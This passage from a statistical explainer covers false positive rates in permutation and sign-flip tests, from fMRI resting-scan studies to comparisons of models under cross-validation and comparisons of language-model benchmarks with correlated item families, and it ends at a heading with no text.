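Some of these remedies brought the false positive rate down to 5% for certain datasets and settings, but none worked in every case. Skewed responses were the first suspected cause, and the first remedy reduced skewness. Since it did not work in every case either, the results suggest that skewness is not the whole explanation.

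The researchers then mapped where the false clusters appeared. At Oulu, where the problem was worst, the maps pointed to veins, especially the superior sagittal sinus, a large vein that runs along the top of the brain. Many volunteers showed a spurious response in the same place. Averaging over people does not remove a signal that they share, so the one-sample test found a group response there. In a two-sample test, both groups have the spurious response, so it cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's.

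The researchers used ICA FIX to remove such signals. This program splits each scan into components and deletes those that a trained classifier labels as noise. Sites differed in what was needed to reach the nominal false positive rate.

| Site | Result for sign flipping |
|---|---|
| Beijing | Close to 5% without cleaning, and closer after it |
| Cambridge | About 5% after cleaning, but only with a two-sided test |
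| Oulu | Still too high after cleaning and a two-sided test; about 5% once the researchers retrained the classifier on Oulu scans |

For the retraining, the researchers labelled components from ten Oulu volunteers by hand. Oulu's images were also coarser. Each measurement covered about twice as much brain volume as in Beijing's images and 2.6 times as much as in Cambridge's, which makes signals from breathing, pulse and blood vessels more prominent. The published comparison covers only one level of image smoothing, because other levels would have needed further retraining.

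Changing the flipping unit would not have solved this problem, because in the vein case the average signal at some places is not zero. The test detects that signal, and the mistake is to interpret it as a response to a task. With related people, the average effect is zero, but the test misestimates how much the observed mean varies by chance.

Something similar could happen on a benchmark if a scoring script wrongly marked down one model's answers for writing numbers with a comma, and such numbers appeared throughout the benchmark. The mean paired difference would then not be zero, even if the models were equally able. With enough items, a sign-flip test would report a difference whether it flipped runs, items or families, and the remedy would be to fix the script.

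### Were the resting scans truly null?

Critics, including the neuroscientist Scott Slotnick in a 2017 editorial, argued that resting scans cannot show how often a test gives false positives, because a resting brain is still active. Slotnick held that the scans reflect the default network, a set of regions active when people rest. He found no false positives when he built null comparisons from one dataset in which people had done tasks.

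Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson (2017) gave three replies in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data*. First, resting activity could produce a group response only if it were synchronised between people, and four different pretend schedules had given similar false positive rates for any one software tool and level of smoothing. Second, the noise left over in real task scans has the same long-range correlation as resting scans, and so do scans of phantoms, which are test objects with no brain in them. Third, the researchers had split people who did a real task into two random groups and found the same false positive rates as with resting data.

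These replies are convincing for the theoretical cluster methods, but less so for sign flipping. The random split used a two-sample test, in which shared artefacts cancel, so it could not have revealed the one-sample problem. The argument from different schedules is also weaker for sign flipping. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson reasoned in their 2015 paper that if consistent trends in the scans caused the excess false positives, the excess would appear only under certain schedules. The theoretical methods failed under all four schedules, but the permutation failures occurred mainly in the Beijing data under two of them, which is closer to what the critics would expect.

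Flandin and Friston objected to the one-sample tests. The study had given every volunteer the same pretend schedule, so it could line up with any fluctuation that occurred at the same time in everyone's scan, such as the scanner's magnetisation settling at the start of a session. They also argued that when even a permutation test rejects too often, the data must contain a real effect and so are not null.

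*Cluster failure revisited* answers the first part of this objection. The public datasets had already dropped the first five images of every scan, which makes a start-up effect less likely. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols also added two new designs, which compared two pretend tasks and had longer rests between events. In one design, every volunteer had a different random schedule. The false positive rates did not improve, and were if anything worse with random schedules.

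Shared veins alone don't easily explain that result. With random schedules, a vein signal should look like a positive response in about half of the volunteers and a negative one in the rest, which is the symmetry that sign flipping needs. One possible reason is that the analyses reused the same people. If each volunteer had a single random schedule, all 1,000 Oulu groups of 40 came from the same 103 brain maps. If the average of those maps happened to lie one standard error above zero at some point in the brain, a one-sided test there would be significant in about 10% of the groups, even though the rate would average 5% over many fresh sets of schedules. Reused data cause a related problem when researchers compare predictive models on cross-validation folds.

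The two sides largely agreed on the second part of the objection. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols accept that physiological noise in the Oulu scans violated the assumption of no consistent activation across people. They kept the Oulu data because they expect many other studies to have scans of similar quality. A researcher using such scans to study a real task could mistake a signal from a vein for a brain response, whether or not the resting data count as null.

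## What happens when predictive models are compared across overlapping data splits?

Common statistical tests produce too many false positives when researchers compare predictive models on overlapping splits of one dataset. The best evidence is the 2026 study by Zeng and colleagues, which tests model comparisons directly instead of brain scans. Thomas Nichols worked on both this study and *Cluster failure*.

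### Why results from different folds are related

In K-fold cross-validation, a researcher divides a dataset into K equal parts, called folds, then trains an algorithm on all but one fold and scores the resulting model on the fold left out. The researcher repeats this K times so that each fold is the test set once. To compare two algorithms, the researcher runs both on the same splits and subtracts one score from the other on each test fold, which gives K paired differences. The same method can compare two kinds of data, such as blood tests and brain scans as predictors of dementia, by training the same algorithm on each separately.

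In ten-fold cross-validation, the test folds do not overlap, but any two training sets share eight of their nine folds. If the dataset happens to contain a few examples that mislead algorithm A, each of them appears in nine of the ten training sets, so A does worse nearly every time. The ten differences in score therefore tend to favour the same algorithm, much as differences on benchmark items from the same family do.

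Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, found that a paired t-test over repeated random splits can have such a high false positive rate that nobody should use it. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, objected that most tests in machine-learning papers ignore variation from the choice of training set.

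### A survey of 210 studies

Zeng and colleagues searched for biomedical articles from June 2020 to June 2025 that used cross-validation to compare models. They included only highly cited journals, those with an impact factor of at least 15. Of the 1,875 articles that compared models, 54% did not clearly report any test or confidence interval. Many others described their procedure too vaguely to judge. In the end, 210 studies named a test and made clear that the test used results from the folds.

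Of those 210 studies, 204 (97%) used a test that assumes independent folds, most often the paired t-test or the Wilcoxon test. The proportion did not vary detectably with the year, the journal's impact factor, its policies on statistical rigour, or whether the researchers shared their data and code. Zeng and colleagues attribute the mistake to a lack of knowledge rather than carelessness, and say they made it themselves in earlier papers.

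Overlapping folds make p-values too small but do not bias the estimated difference between the models, so a large difference may well remain significant under a valid test. The 97% is therefore not an estimate of how many findings are false.

### Two models with equal expected performance

To measure false positive rates, Zeng and colleagues needed pairs of models that differed but were equally good on average. They drew a sample from a large dataset, for example 1,000 images of handwritten digits, and made two copies. In each copy, they shuffled the labels of 10% of the images, chosen at random and independently of the other copy. They then trained the same algorithm on both copies with the same folds and scored both sets of models against the original labels.

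The resulting models make different mistakes because they learned from different wrong labels. Neither copy has an advantage in expectation, so any significant difference is a false positive. In any one sample, though, one copy's wrong labels may do more harm. Most of those labels stay in the training set from one fold to the next, so the same copy tends to lose across folds.

The researchers used four datasets, whose tasks were to recognise digits, predict people's ages from the volumes of their brain regions, classify forest cover from map data, and predict a property of metabolic networks. They varied the sample size from 100 to 2,000 and the share of shuffled labels from 10% to 100%, and chose the algorithm's settings in three ways, which gave 420 scenarios.

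In each scenario, they repeated the comparison on up to 100 samples with no examples in common. This avoids a weakness of the resting-scan studies, which drew many overlapping groups from the same volunteers. But the 420 scenarios have limited variety, since they come from only four datasets with one algorithm for each.

In *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*, Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues use another method to create equally good models. They alter one trained classifier in two different ways.

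### False positives with one round and with thirty

The table shows false positive rates at a nominal level of 5% for 10-fold cross-validation done once and repeated 30 times with new random folds.

| Data | Test and input | Once | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 420 scenarios | t-test or Wilcoxon test, fold averages | 19% | 77% |
| Forest cover | t-test, fold averages | 13% | 72% |
| Forest cover | DeLong's test, individual examples | 21% | 77% |
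| Metabolic networks | t-test, fold averages | 24% | 81% |
| Metabolic networks | t-test, individual examples | 38% | 84% |

DeLong's test compares how well two classifiers rank positive cases above negative ones. Like the t-test in the last row, it uses every example separately instead of one average per fold. The same pair of trained models is tested on every example in a fold, so the differences between the models on those examples may be even more correlated than the fold averages are.

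With one round of cross-validation, the t-test and the Wilcoxon test had false positive rates clearly above 5% in about 64% of the scenarios. Zeng and colleagues counted a scenario only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the rate lay above 5%. With 100 samples, that requires at least ten false positives, so the count misses milder failures. After 30 rounds, both tests failed in every scenario.

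The sign-flip test also had too high a false positive rate when it gave each fold its own sign, probably close to the t-test's.

A single correlation between folds can explain both averages in the table's first row. Let J be the number of paired differences and ρ the correlation between any two of them. Correlated differences rise and fall together, so their sample variance s² is on average only σ²(1 − ρ). The true variance of their mean is therefore larger than the t-test's estimate, s²/J, by a factor of about

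(1 + (J − 1)ρ) / (1 − ρ).

The factor here includes 1 − ρ because all the folds come from one dataset. The earlier design effect left it out because, with many independent families, s² captures nearly all of σ². If ρ = 0.13, the factor is about 2.5 for ten differences, and a t-test gives 19% false positives. For 300 differences, the factor is about 46 and the rate is 77%. Both rates match the simulations, but 0.13 was chosen to fit the first rate, not measured. The correlation between folds from different rounds may also differ from the correlation between folds from the same round.

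Repeating cross-validation is still useful. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) finds that more repetitions reduce the variance of benchmark results surprisingly well. At ρ = 0.13, going from one round to 30 lowers the variance of the mean difference by about 39%. The ordinary t-test goes wrong because it assumes a 97% reduction.

### Why flipping whole groups does not work here

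Flipping signs together within each family works for related people, but the same approach fails for cross-validation on a single dataset. Every fold depends on every other, so all the folds form one group. The only possible sign patterns are the original and its complete reversal, which give means of the same size, so the two-sided p-value is always 1.

Researchers can flip whole groups when they have several independent datasets. Zeng and colleagues recommend a Wilcoxon test with one difference per dataset when there are more than five datasets. Five datasets allow only 32 sign patterns, so the smallest two-sided p-value would be 2/32, or about 0.06. Six allow a p-value of 2/64, or about 0.03, but only if the same model wins on all of them. The test has low power with fewer than ten datasets, and biomedical researchers often struggle to find even two or three comparable ones.

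### The corrected resampled t-test

A test on one dataset has to allow for the correlation between folds, but ordinary cross-validation results are not enough to estimate it. The folds provide a mean and a sample variance, but there are three unknowns: the true mean, the true variance and the correlation. The same spread in results could come from a large variance with a high correlation or a smaller variance with a low one.

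The corrected resampled t-test, which comes from Nadeau and Bengio's work, fills the gap with an assumption. It takes the correlation to be equal to the share of the dataset in each test fold, which is 0.1 for ten folds. The statistic is

t = d̄ / √[(1/J + n_test/n_train) × s²],

where d̄ is the mean difference, and n_test and n_train are the numbers of examples in the test and training sets. The ordinary t-test has only 1/J inside the inner brackets. For ten folds, the added term is 1/9, and it stays the same however often the researcher repeats the procedure. Extra rounds therefore cannot shrink the standard error below about a third of s.

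*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example of 50 paired differences from 10-fold cross-validation, with a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.040. The ordinary standard error is about 0.0057, which gives t = 4.4 and a p-value below 0.0001. The correction raises the standard error to 0.0145, so t falls to 1.73 and p rises to 0.091.

If the real correlation is higher than assumed, the corrected test still gives too many false positives. At ρ = 0.13, its false positive rate after 30 rounds of 10-fold cross-validation would be about 9%. In simulations by Zeng and colleagues, the rate was significantly above 5% in 44% of the scenarios with ten folds and 19% of those with five. The test performed correctly when they simulated equal models in another way, so whether the assumption is good enough depends on the data and the algorithm.

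Some studies also misapply the correction by averaging the ten folds in each round and entering the 30 averages into the test. Unlike averages for separate benchmark items, these averages all describe the same dataset, and averaging removes much of the noise that made the fold results differ. If the results from any two folds have a correlation of 0.13, two of these averages have a correlation of about 0.6, but the test still assumes 0.1.

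Two other tests kept their false positive rates at 5% or below but lost a lot of power. The 5×2 t-test, which Dietterich proposed for algorithms that can be run ten times, repeats 2-fold cross-validation five times. It uses all ten differences to estimate the variance but only one of them to estimate the gap between the models. The empirical test of differences calculates a p-value by doubling the share of folds won by the model that wins less often. It had the lowest power of the main tests that allow for dependence.

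### The split-half test

Zeng and colleagues propose a test called SHARP, short for Split-HAlf RePeated, which estimates the correlation instead of assuming it.

1. Divide the dataset at random into two halves.
2. Run cross-validation separately in each half, and average the differences between the two models within that half.
3. Repeat with new random halves, for example 60 times with five folds.
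4. Estimate the variance and the correlation from all the half-dataset averages, and use them to test whether the overall mean difference is zero.

The two halves in a repetition share no examples, so their results are independent. Half the average squared difference between them therefore estimates the full variance, σ². Results from different repetitions share examples and are correlated, so the same calculation across repetitions estimates σ²(1 − ρ). Dividing the second estimate by the first and subtracting the result from 1 gives an estimate of ρ.

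SHARP controlled its false positive rate in nearly all 420 scenarios. With five folds, it detected real differences 27.8 percentage points more often than the 5×2 test did, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference 96% of the time. Its advantage over the corrected t-test is less certain, because the two had similar power in the alternative simulations. The researchers who designed SHARP also ran these comparisons.

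The main drawback of SHARP is that each model trains on less data, only 40% of the full dataset with five folds. If one algorithm is better with little data and another with more, SHARP may favour the wrong one for someone who plans to train on all the data. Zeng and colleagues therefore consider the corrected t-test a reasonable alternative for small datasets.

SHARP also requires the examples to be independent. If a dataset contained many siblings, random splitting would put some sibling pairs in different halves, so the halves would no longer be independent.

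### What applies to language-model benchmarks

The 19% and 77% figures do not apply to an ordinary comparison of two language models. *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes between comparing predictors, which are finished models, and comparing learning algorithms, which produce models from data. Cross-validation is usually used to compare algorithms, so luck in the training data counts as noise. Benchmarks are usually used to compare finished models. A model that is better because its training happened to go well is still better, so a test should be able to detect the difference.

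When two finished models answer the same questions, their paired differences do not depend on one another through overlapping training folds. Dietterich found that, of the tests he studied, only McNemar's test had an acceptable false positive rate for algorithms that can be run only once. Zeng and colleagues also consider paired tests valid when researchers train once and use a separate test set once, but they advise against a single split for small datasets because the result can depend heavily on which examples are in the test set.

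The same problem can arise when developers compare training methods. Suppose a team trains models with two fine-tuning methods on ten overlapping portions of its data to see which method is better. Because the portions overlap, the ten differences are correlated, as they are across cross-validation folds, and flipping their signs separately would give too many false positives. The team could avoid this by testing one finished model from each method on many independent questions, but a significant result would show only that one model is better than the other, and the method that produced the better model might still lose after training on different data.

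Zeng and colleagues also assume that the test examples are independent when they approve of paired tests on a single test set. Benchmark questions that share a passage or template may not be independent, even if each model is trained only once.

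## Is correlation between benchmark items enough to cause false positives?

Correlation between benchmark items is not enough to cause false positives. Items can be strongly correlated in difficulty without harming the sign-flip test, because both models face the same difficulty and it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The test can give too many false positives when the paired differences are correlated, which happens when one model tends to beat the other across a whole family of items. Even then, whether a significant result is a false positive depends on which of three reasonable meanings of "no true difference" is used.

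Let δᵢ be the expected difference on item i, which is the average gap between models A and B over endless reruns of that item. The paired difference that an analyst sees is

dᵢ = δᵢ + εᵢ,

where εᵢ is the luck of the particular runs. It averages zero, and it is independent from item to item if the models answer each item separately.

The equal-behaviour null is that both models have the same distribution of scores on every item, so every δᵢ is zero. The *fixed-benchmark null* is that the δᵢ average zero over the benchmark's own items, though individual δᵢ can differ from zero. The *population null* is that the δᵢ average zero over the wider population that the items or families came from.

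### Equal behaviour on every item

Suppose two models are compared on a benchmark with ten questions about each passage. Half of the passages are easy, and each model has a 90% chance of answering any question about them correctly. The other half are hard, and each model has a 10% chance. One model's scores on two questions about the same passage then have a correlation of 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. The design effect for that model's average score is 1 + 9 × 0.64 = 6.76, so a standard error calculated as if the questions were independent would be 2.6 times too small.

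The comparison between the models has no such problem. Writing Aᵢ and Bᵢ for the two models' scores on item i, the covariance of two paired differences is

Cov(dᵢ, dⱼ) = Cov(Aᵢ, Aⱼ) + Cov(Bᵢ, Bⱼ) − Cov(Aᵢ, Bⱼ) − Cov(Bᵢ, Aⱼ).

For two questions on the same passage, all four covariances on the right are 0.16, so they cancel. The design effect for the paired differences is therefore 1, and flipping the sign of each item's difference separately keeps the false positive rate at or below 5%.

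This holds exactly at any sample size. Disagreements may be more common on some passages than on others, so the sizes of the differences can depend on one another. But the sign of each disagreement is still equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, and the sign-flip test requires only that.

A large correction for one model's score is therefore weak evidence that a comparison needs a large correction. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends standard errors that account for related questions, and finds that for single models they can be about three times the naive ones. Miller gives a separate formula for comparing two models, which uses the paired differences directly.

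In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) proposes a regression in which each question and each family of questions has its own difficulty, shared by all models. He notes that the family term contributes little to differences between models. When he fitted the regression to six models' answers to 1,497 questions in 14 subjects, the standard error of a difference between models was 0.0130, almost the same as the 0.0128 from ordinary paired tests. This agreement doesn't rule out false positives from correlation within subjects, because the regression has no term for a subject in which one model does unusually well.

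The equal-behaviour null is also stricter than what most people want to test. If each model always gives the same answer to the same question, the null holds only if both get exactly the same questions right, so a single question that only one model gets right disproves it. Models whose answers vary randomly could have equal chances of being right on every item, but two different models almost certainly don't. Chandrahas nevertheless describes the item-level test as a test of this null, with the two models exchangeable on each item.

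Statisticians have long known about the same problem in experiments on people. Fisher's test assumes the sharp null, which *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) defines as the hypothesis that a treatment changes nothing for anyone. Researchers usually want to test the weak null, that the treatment has no effect on average. According to *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (2018), some tests that are exact under the sharp null have the wrong error rate under the weak null, even in large samples.

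### Equal on average over exactly these items

Now suppose that A is better on some items and B on others, and that the advantages cancel exactly over the benchmark. If an analyst reruns both models on the same items, only the luck of the runs changes. The real variance of the mean difference is therefore

(1/n²) Σ Var(εᵢ).

The sign flips also reverse the fixed differences δᵢ, so the variance of the flipped means is on average

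(1/n²) Σ [Var(εᵢ) + δᵢ²].

The flipped means vary more than the observed mean does, so the test is conservative. Item families don't change this, because the δᵢ are fixed and the luck is independent across items. An advantage shared by a whole family only adds to the δᵢ² terms.

For example, suppose A has a 60% chance of answering correctly and B a 40% chance on half of the items, and the reverse on the other half. Each δᵢ² is 0.04, and the run variance is 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. The test assumes a variance of 0.48 + 0.04 = 0.52, so the real variance is 92% of the assumed one, and the false positive rate is about 4%. Averaging eight runs per item cuts the run variance to 0.06 but leaves the 0.04 unchanged, which lowers the false positive rate to about 1%.

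Wang calls the two parts prediction noise and data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, data noise typically produces less than half as much standard error as prediction noise. With one run per item, the false positive rate under the fixed-benchmark null would then be between about 3% and 5%, so the test rejects only slightly less often than it should.

The caution matters more when answers hardly vary from run to run. In Wang's earlier example, B answers 52 of 100 questions correctly and A answers 50. If neither model ever changes its answers, we know without a test that B is better on those 100 questions, but a sign-flip test would still find no significant difference.

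*New Report* (2026), which announces a guide from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is accuracy on the questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is accuracy on the broader set of similar questions. The usual standard error gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

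The variance argument applies to large samples. Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026) prove a related result for small samples in *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null*. In experiments where a coin toss decides which member of each matched pair gets a treatment, and the outcome is yes or no, McNemar's test, which is the same as the sign-flip test for such data, keeps its nominal level when the treatment has no effect on average. Runs of AI models are not treatments assigned by coin toss, so this result supports the benchmark case only by analogy.

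Sudijono and colleagues also show that randomization tests can reject too often when outcomes are not binary. This can happen on benchmarks that give partial credit if the chance variation between runs is skewed as described earlier, with many narrow wins and a few heavy losses.

### One model wins whole families

Under the population null, the benchmark's families are a sample, and other families could have been drawn instead. A model trained on a lot of legal text might do better on most questions about a legal passage and worse on most questions about a medical one. This family-wide advantage is the *model-by-family effect*. Each expected difference is then the sum of a family part, shared by all items in the family, and an item part of its own:

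δᵢ = g + hᵢ.

The two parts and the run luck have variances σ_g², σ_h² and σ_ε². Two differences from the same family share only g, so their covariance is σ_g² and their correlation is

ρ = σ_g² / (σ_g² + σ_h² + σ_ε²).

Difficulty shared by both models does not appear in this formula. Advantages on individual items and run luck appear only in the denominator, so they lower the correlation. The correlation ρ is zero when σ_g² is zero.

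With n items in F families of equal size, the true variance of the mean difference is σ_g²/F + (σ_h² + σ_ε²)/n. Flipping items separately gives a reference variance of (σ_g² + σ_h² + σ_ε²)/n. The test's only error is therefore that it divides the variance of the family effect, σ_g², by the number of items, n, instead of the number of families, F.

The table shows false positive rates for item-level flipping, calculated with the normal approximation for 200 items in 20 families of ten. In the last three rows, one model has a 60% chance of success on each item and the other has 40%.

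| Which model has the advantage? | Null hypothesis | One run per item | Eight runs averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither, on any item | Equal-behaviour | 5% | 5% |
| A on exactly half of the items, B on the rest | Fixed-benchmark | 4% | 1% |
| Chosen by coin toss for each item | Population | 5% | 5% |
| Chosen by coin toss for each family | Population | 13% | 36% |

The test works in the third row, even though the models differ on every item, because the advantages are independent. The advantages are just as large in the fourth row, and the false positive rate rises only because items in a family share them.

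Averaging over runs makes the failure in the last row worse. It reduces the independent noise in the differences but leaves the family effect, so ρ rises from 0.08 with one run to 0.4 with eight. With unlimited runs, about half of all comparisons would be significant. Averaging is still worthwhile, but an analyst who averages many runs has more reason to flip signs by family.

Some papers test a claim about a population of tasks without addressing correlation between the tasks. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) flips signs by task to test whether the population mean difference is zero, and says the test needs only the symmetry that this hypothesis implies. But a mean of zero does not imply symmetry, and symmetry of each difference would not be enough if tasks came in related groups. *FDE-Bench* makes a weaker assumption, that the two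 models' names can be swapped for a whole family of tasks at once.

A re-analysis of GSM-Symbolic shows how counting families can change a published conclusion. GSM-Symbolic turned 100 school math problems into templates, each with 50 variants that used new names and numbers. It reported that 25 models consistently did worse on the variants than on the originals. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of these models and treated the templates as a sample. Only eight models showed a significant change when tested individually.

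Długosz and colleagues compare two versions of the questions for one model, but the statistical problem is the same. Their regression includes a separate difficulty for each template but not a separate response to the rewording, much as Mandujano Reyes leaves out the model-by-family effect. But they calculated their p-values by resampling whole templates, which does allow for the rewording affecting some templates more than others.

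### Something that favours one model on every item

All the items in a benchmark may also share a prompt template, an answer-extraction program, or a grader. If this shared component suits model A better, it adds the same advantage t to every expected difference. The mean difference is then centred on t instead of zero, even if the models are equally able.

Neither item-level nor family-level flipping can remove this advantage, because it has the same sign in every item and every family. Adding items raises the false positive rate. Suppose the template gives A an undeserved advantage of two percentage points and the paired differences have a variance of 0.52, as in the single-run cases above. About 14% of comparisons are then significant with 1,000 independent items, and about 79% with 10,000. By contrast, a model-by-family effect produces roughly the same false positive rate however many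 families there are.

The vein signals in brain scans were a similar case, since an artefact shared by many volunteers looked like a response to a task.

Prompt settings can have much larger effects than two points. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) compared small open models on 2,365 science questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points when the prompt contained no solved examples. With the same two solved examples before every question, Qwen led by 16.6 points. Both gaps were statistically significant, and each was an average over 16 combinations of wording and answer order.

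Much of the reversal came from the format of the examples. With the answer options in their original order, Llama's accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.89 when Li and Ni presented the examples as earlier turns in a chat. Adding questions would not have revealed this effect to an analyst who had used only one format.

The researchers also compared each model with itself, using half of the wordings and answer orders on one side and half on the other. A method that pooled the results obtained with and without solved examples produced a false winner in 18.7% of these comparisons. Requiring the same winner with and without examples reduced the rate to 3.6%.

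Agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, depend similarly on their *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed nine agent benchmarks from one leaderboard to see how reliably they rank the underlying models. They measured reliability from 0 to 1, as the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. Reliability was 0.148 on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 web-browsing tasks run with two scaffolds, and would rise only to 0.153 with infinitely many similar tasks.

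The same data can support a narrower claim about combinations of model and scaffold. When Hardy and colleagues ranked these combinations instead of models, reliability was at least 0.935 on every benchmark. An advantage that comes from a scaffold holds for someone who will use that scaffold, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know which model is better in general.

The same question applies to graders and scoring rules. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) runs a separate sign-flip test for each combination of scoring rubric and sampling temperature, and interprets each significant result as applying only to that combination.

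The remedy is to vary the common factor. If an analyst uses several templates, each with its own set of item families, they can treat each template as one larger family and give all its items the same random sign. The templates have to resemble a sample of those that people might use, and a handful of templates allows only a few sign patterns. With only one template, the result applies only to that template.

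### These questions, or the ability they sample?

People who study benchmarks disagree about whether a result should be taken to measure performance on the questions asked or the ability behind the answers. This matters for choosing a test, because a model-by-family effect causes false positives under the population null but not under the fixed-benchmark null.

The best argument for the fixed-benchmark reading is that benchmarks are not random samples of anything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a benchmark as "a curated selection of questions and answers". Benchmark developers write questions, discard some, and keep the ones they consider clear or hard enough. They don't sample from a list of all possible questions, because nobody has one. Miller, who uses the population reading, calls the population "hypothetical, infinite, unseen".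 Nobody can draw from it repeatedly to measure a false positive rate, whereas anyone can rerun the models on the same questions.

Sometimes the questions themselves are what matters. Wang's examples are a driving test with a published question list and important open problems that people want solved for their own sake. Questions can also be sampled at random from a fixed benchmark. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) treat the benchmark as a finite population and choose which questions to ask when asking all of them would cost too much.

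The argument for the population reading is that few people care about the particular questions. They look at a math benchmark to learn which model will do better on their own math problems. Wang gives an example in which each question of a 100-question benchmark has a 50% chance of leaking into each model's training data. Each model correctly answers only the questions that leaked into its own data, and by luck slightly more of them leak to B. B then leads in every rerun. The lead is real on these questions but would not carry over to new ones.

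*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) describes a thought experiment from psychology that Coleman proposed in 1964 and Clark took up in 1973. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs, tests people on them, and finds a significantly higher result for nouns. Another picks different words and finds a significantly higher result for verbs. Both results can be correct for the words tested, but neither supports a claim about nouns and verbs in general. Clark called the mistake of generalizing this way the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

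The population reading fits most claims about models better. Such claims are more doubtful because the items were not randomly sampled, and the fixed-benchmark reading does not reduce that doubt because it does not cover other questions. Item-level flipping already treats the choice of items as random, which is why it is conservative for a fixed benchmark. An analyst who uses it for a claim about ability needs a good reason not to treat the choice of passages or templates as random too.

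Li and Ni suggest treating a setting as fixed if the reported result names it, as in "two-shot accuracy", and otherwise averaging over it if its values are interchangeable. By the same rule, subjects can be treated as fixed when a claim is explicitly about performance in those 14 subjects. The passages in a reading test are usually interchangeable, and so are the invented companies in *APEX-Accounting*, so claims about reading or bookkeeping should account for random variation in which passages or companies were chosen.

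The objection about sampling still holds when item selection favours one model. Suppose two models each answer a random half of a large pool of questions correctly, and the benchmark includes only questions that model A gets wrong. A scores 0% and B about 50%, although they do equally well on the full pool. Because the selection rule puts A at a disadvantage on every item, it produces a significant result whichever flipping unit the analyst chooses, as a shared template does.

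## How strongly are model differences correlated on real benchmarks?

On MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice benchmark, paired differences within a subject are almost uncorrelated when two models give similar answers. When their answers are less similar, the correlation is high enough to cause many false positives if the subjects are treated as a sample from a larger set. The better-known correlations for related questions are for one model's scores, but the false positive formula uses the correlation between paired differences.

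### Figures for one model's scores

Current advice on related benchmark questions comes largely from Miller, who used Anthropic models to measure the effect of these question families in three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages. Unlike the naive standard error in the table, the clustered one allows for correlation within a family.

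| Benchmark | Questions | Families | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

The last column is calculated from Miller's figures. Squaring the ratio gives the design effect, which equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and solving for ρ gives the correlation. Here m is the average family size, so the value for DROP is too high if some passages have many more questions than others.

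If paired differences had the same design effects, item-level flipping would give false positive rates of about 52% on DROP, 30% on MGSM and 7% on RACE-H. The true rates are probably lower, because subtracting one model's scores from the other's cancels out difficulty common to both.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, made 40 comparisons among five open models on four benchmarks. The median comparison needed 2.15 times as many items with an unpaired test as with a paired one, so pairing typically removed slightly more than half of the variance.

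However, paired differences can correlate more strongly than a single model's scores. Suppose each model's score on an item has a variance of 0.25. Of this, 0.15 comes from the item's own difficulty, which affects both models equally, and 0.01 comes from a strength or weakness specific to that model across the whole family of items. One model's scores on two items from the same family then correlate at 0.01/0.25 = 0.04. Subtracting one model's score from the other's removes the 0.15 and leaves a variance of 2 × 0.10 = 0.20, of which 0.02 is common to the family. The paired differences therefore correlate at 0.02/0.20 = 0.10.

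Miller gives a formula for the clustered standard error of a difference but no measured value, and the paper's model comparisons use invented scores for two fictional models. Miller also gives a shortcut that combines the two models' standard errors with the correlation between their scores, but this can mislead when questions come in families. In the earlier example of easy and hard passages, the two models' scores on a question correlate at 0.64, but their average scores over different samples of passages correlate at about 0.95. Combining clustered standard errors with the 0.64 correlation would make the standard error of the difference 2.6 times too large.

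*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on maintaining industrial equipment, provides another single-model figure. Its questions derive from 118 expert rules, with about 45 questions per rule. The paper reports correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 between questions from the same rule, and a design effect of about 40. Other figures in the paper suggest that both are too high. The standard deviation of a model's accuracy across rules averaged 0.222, which implies a correlation of only about 0.2 between single questions. At that correlation, the average of 45 questions would have a reliability of about 0.9, so the reported correlations may describe rule averages instead of single questions. With a correlation of 0.2, the design effect for one model would be about 10.

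*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, shows why the distinction matters for choosing a correction. Four models each answered 120 prompts five times. Answers to the same prompt correlated at 0.258, and the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. The paper corrects for the design effect when comparing groups of prompts but not when comparing models, because every model answered every prompt and sharing prompts makes those comparisons more precise. That reasoning does not cover cases where one model names people unusually often on certain prompts.

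### Subjects on MMLU-Pro

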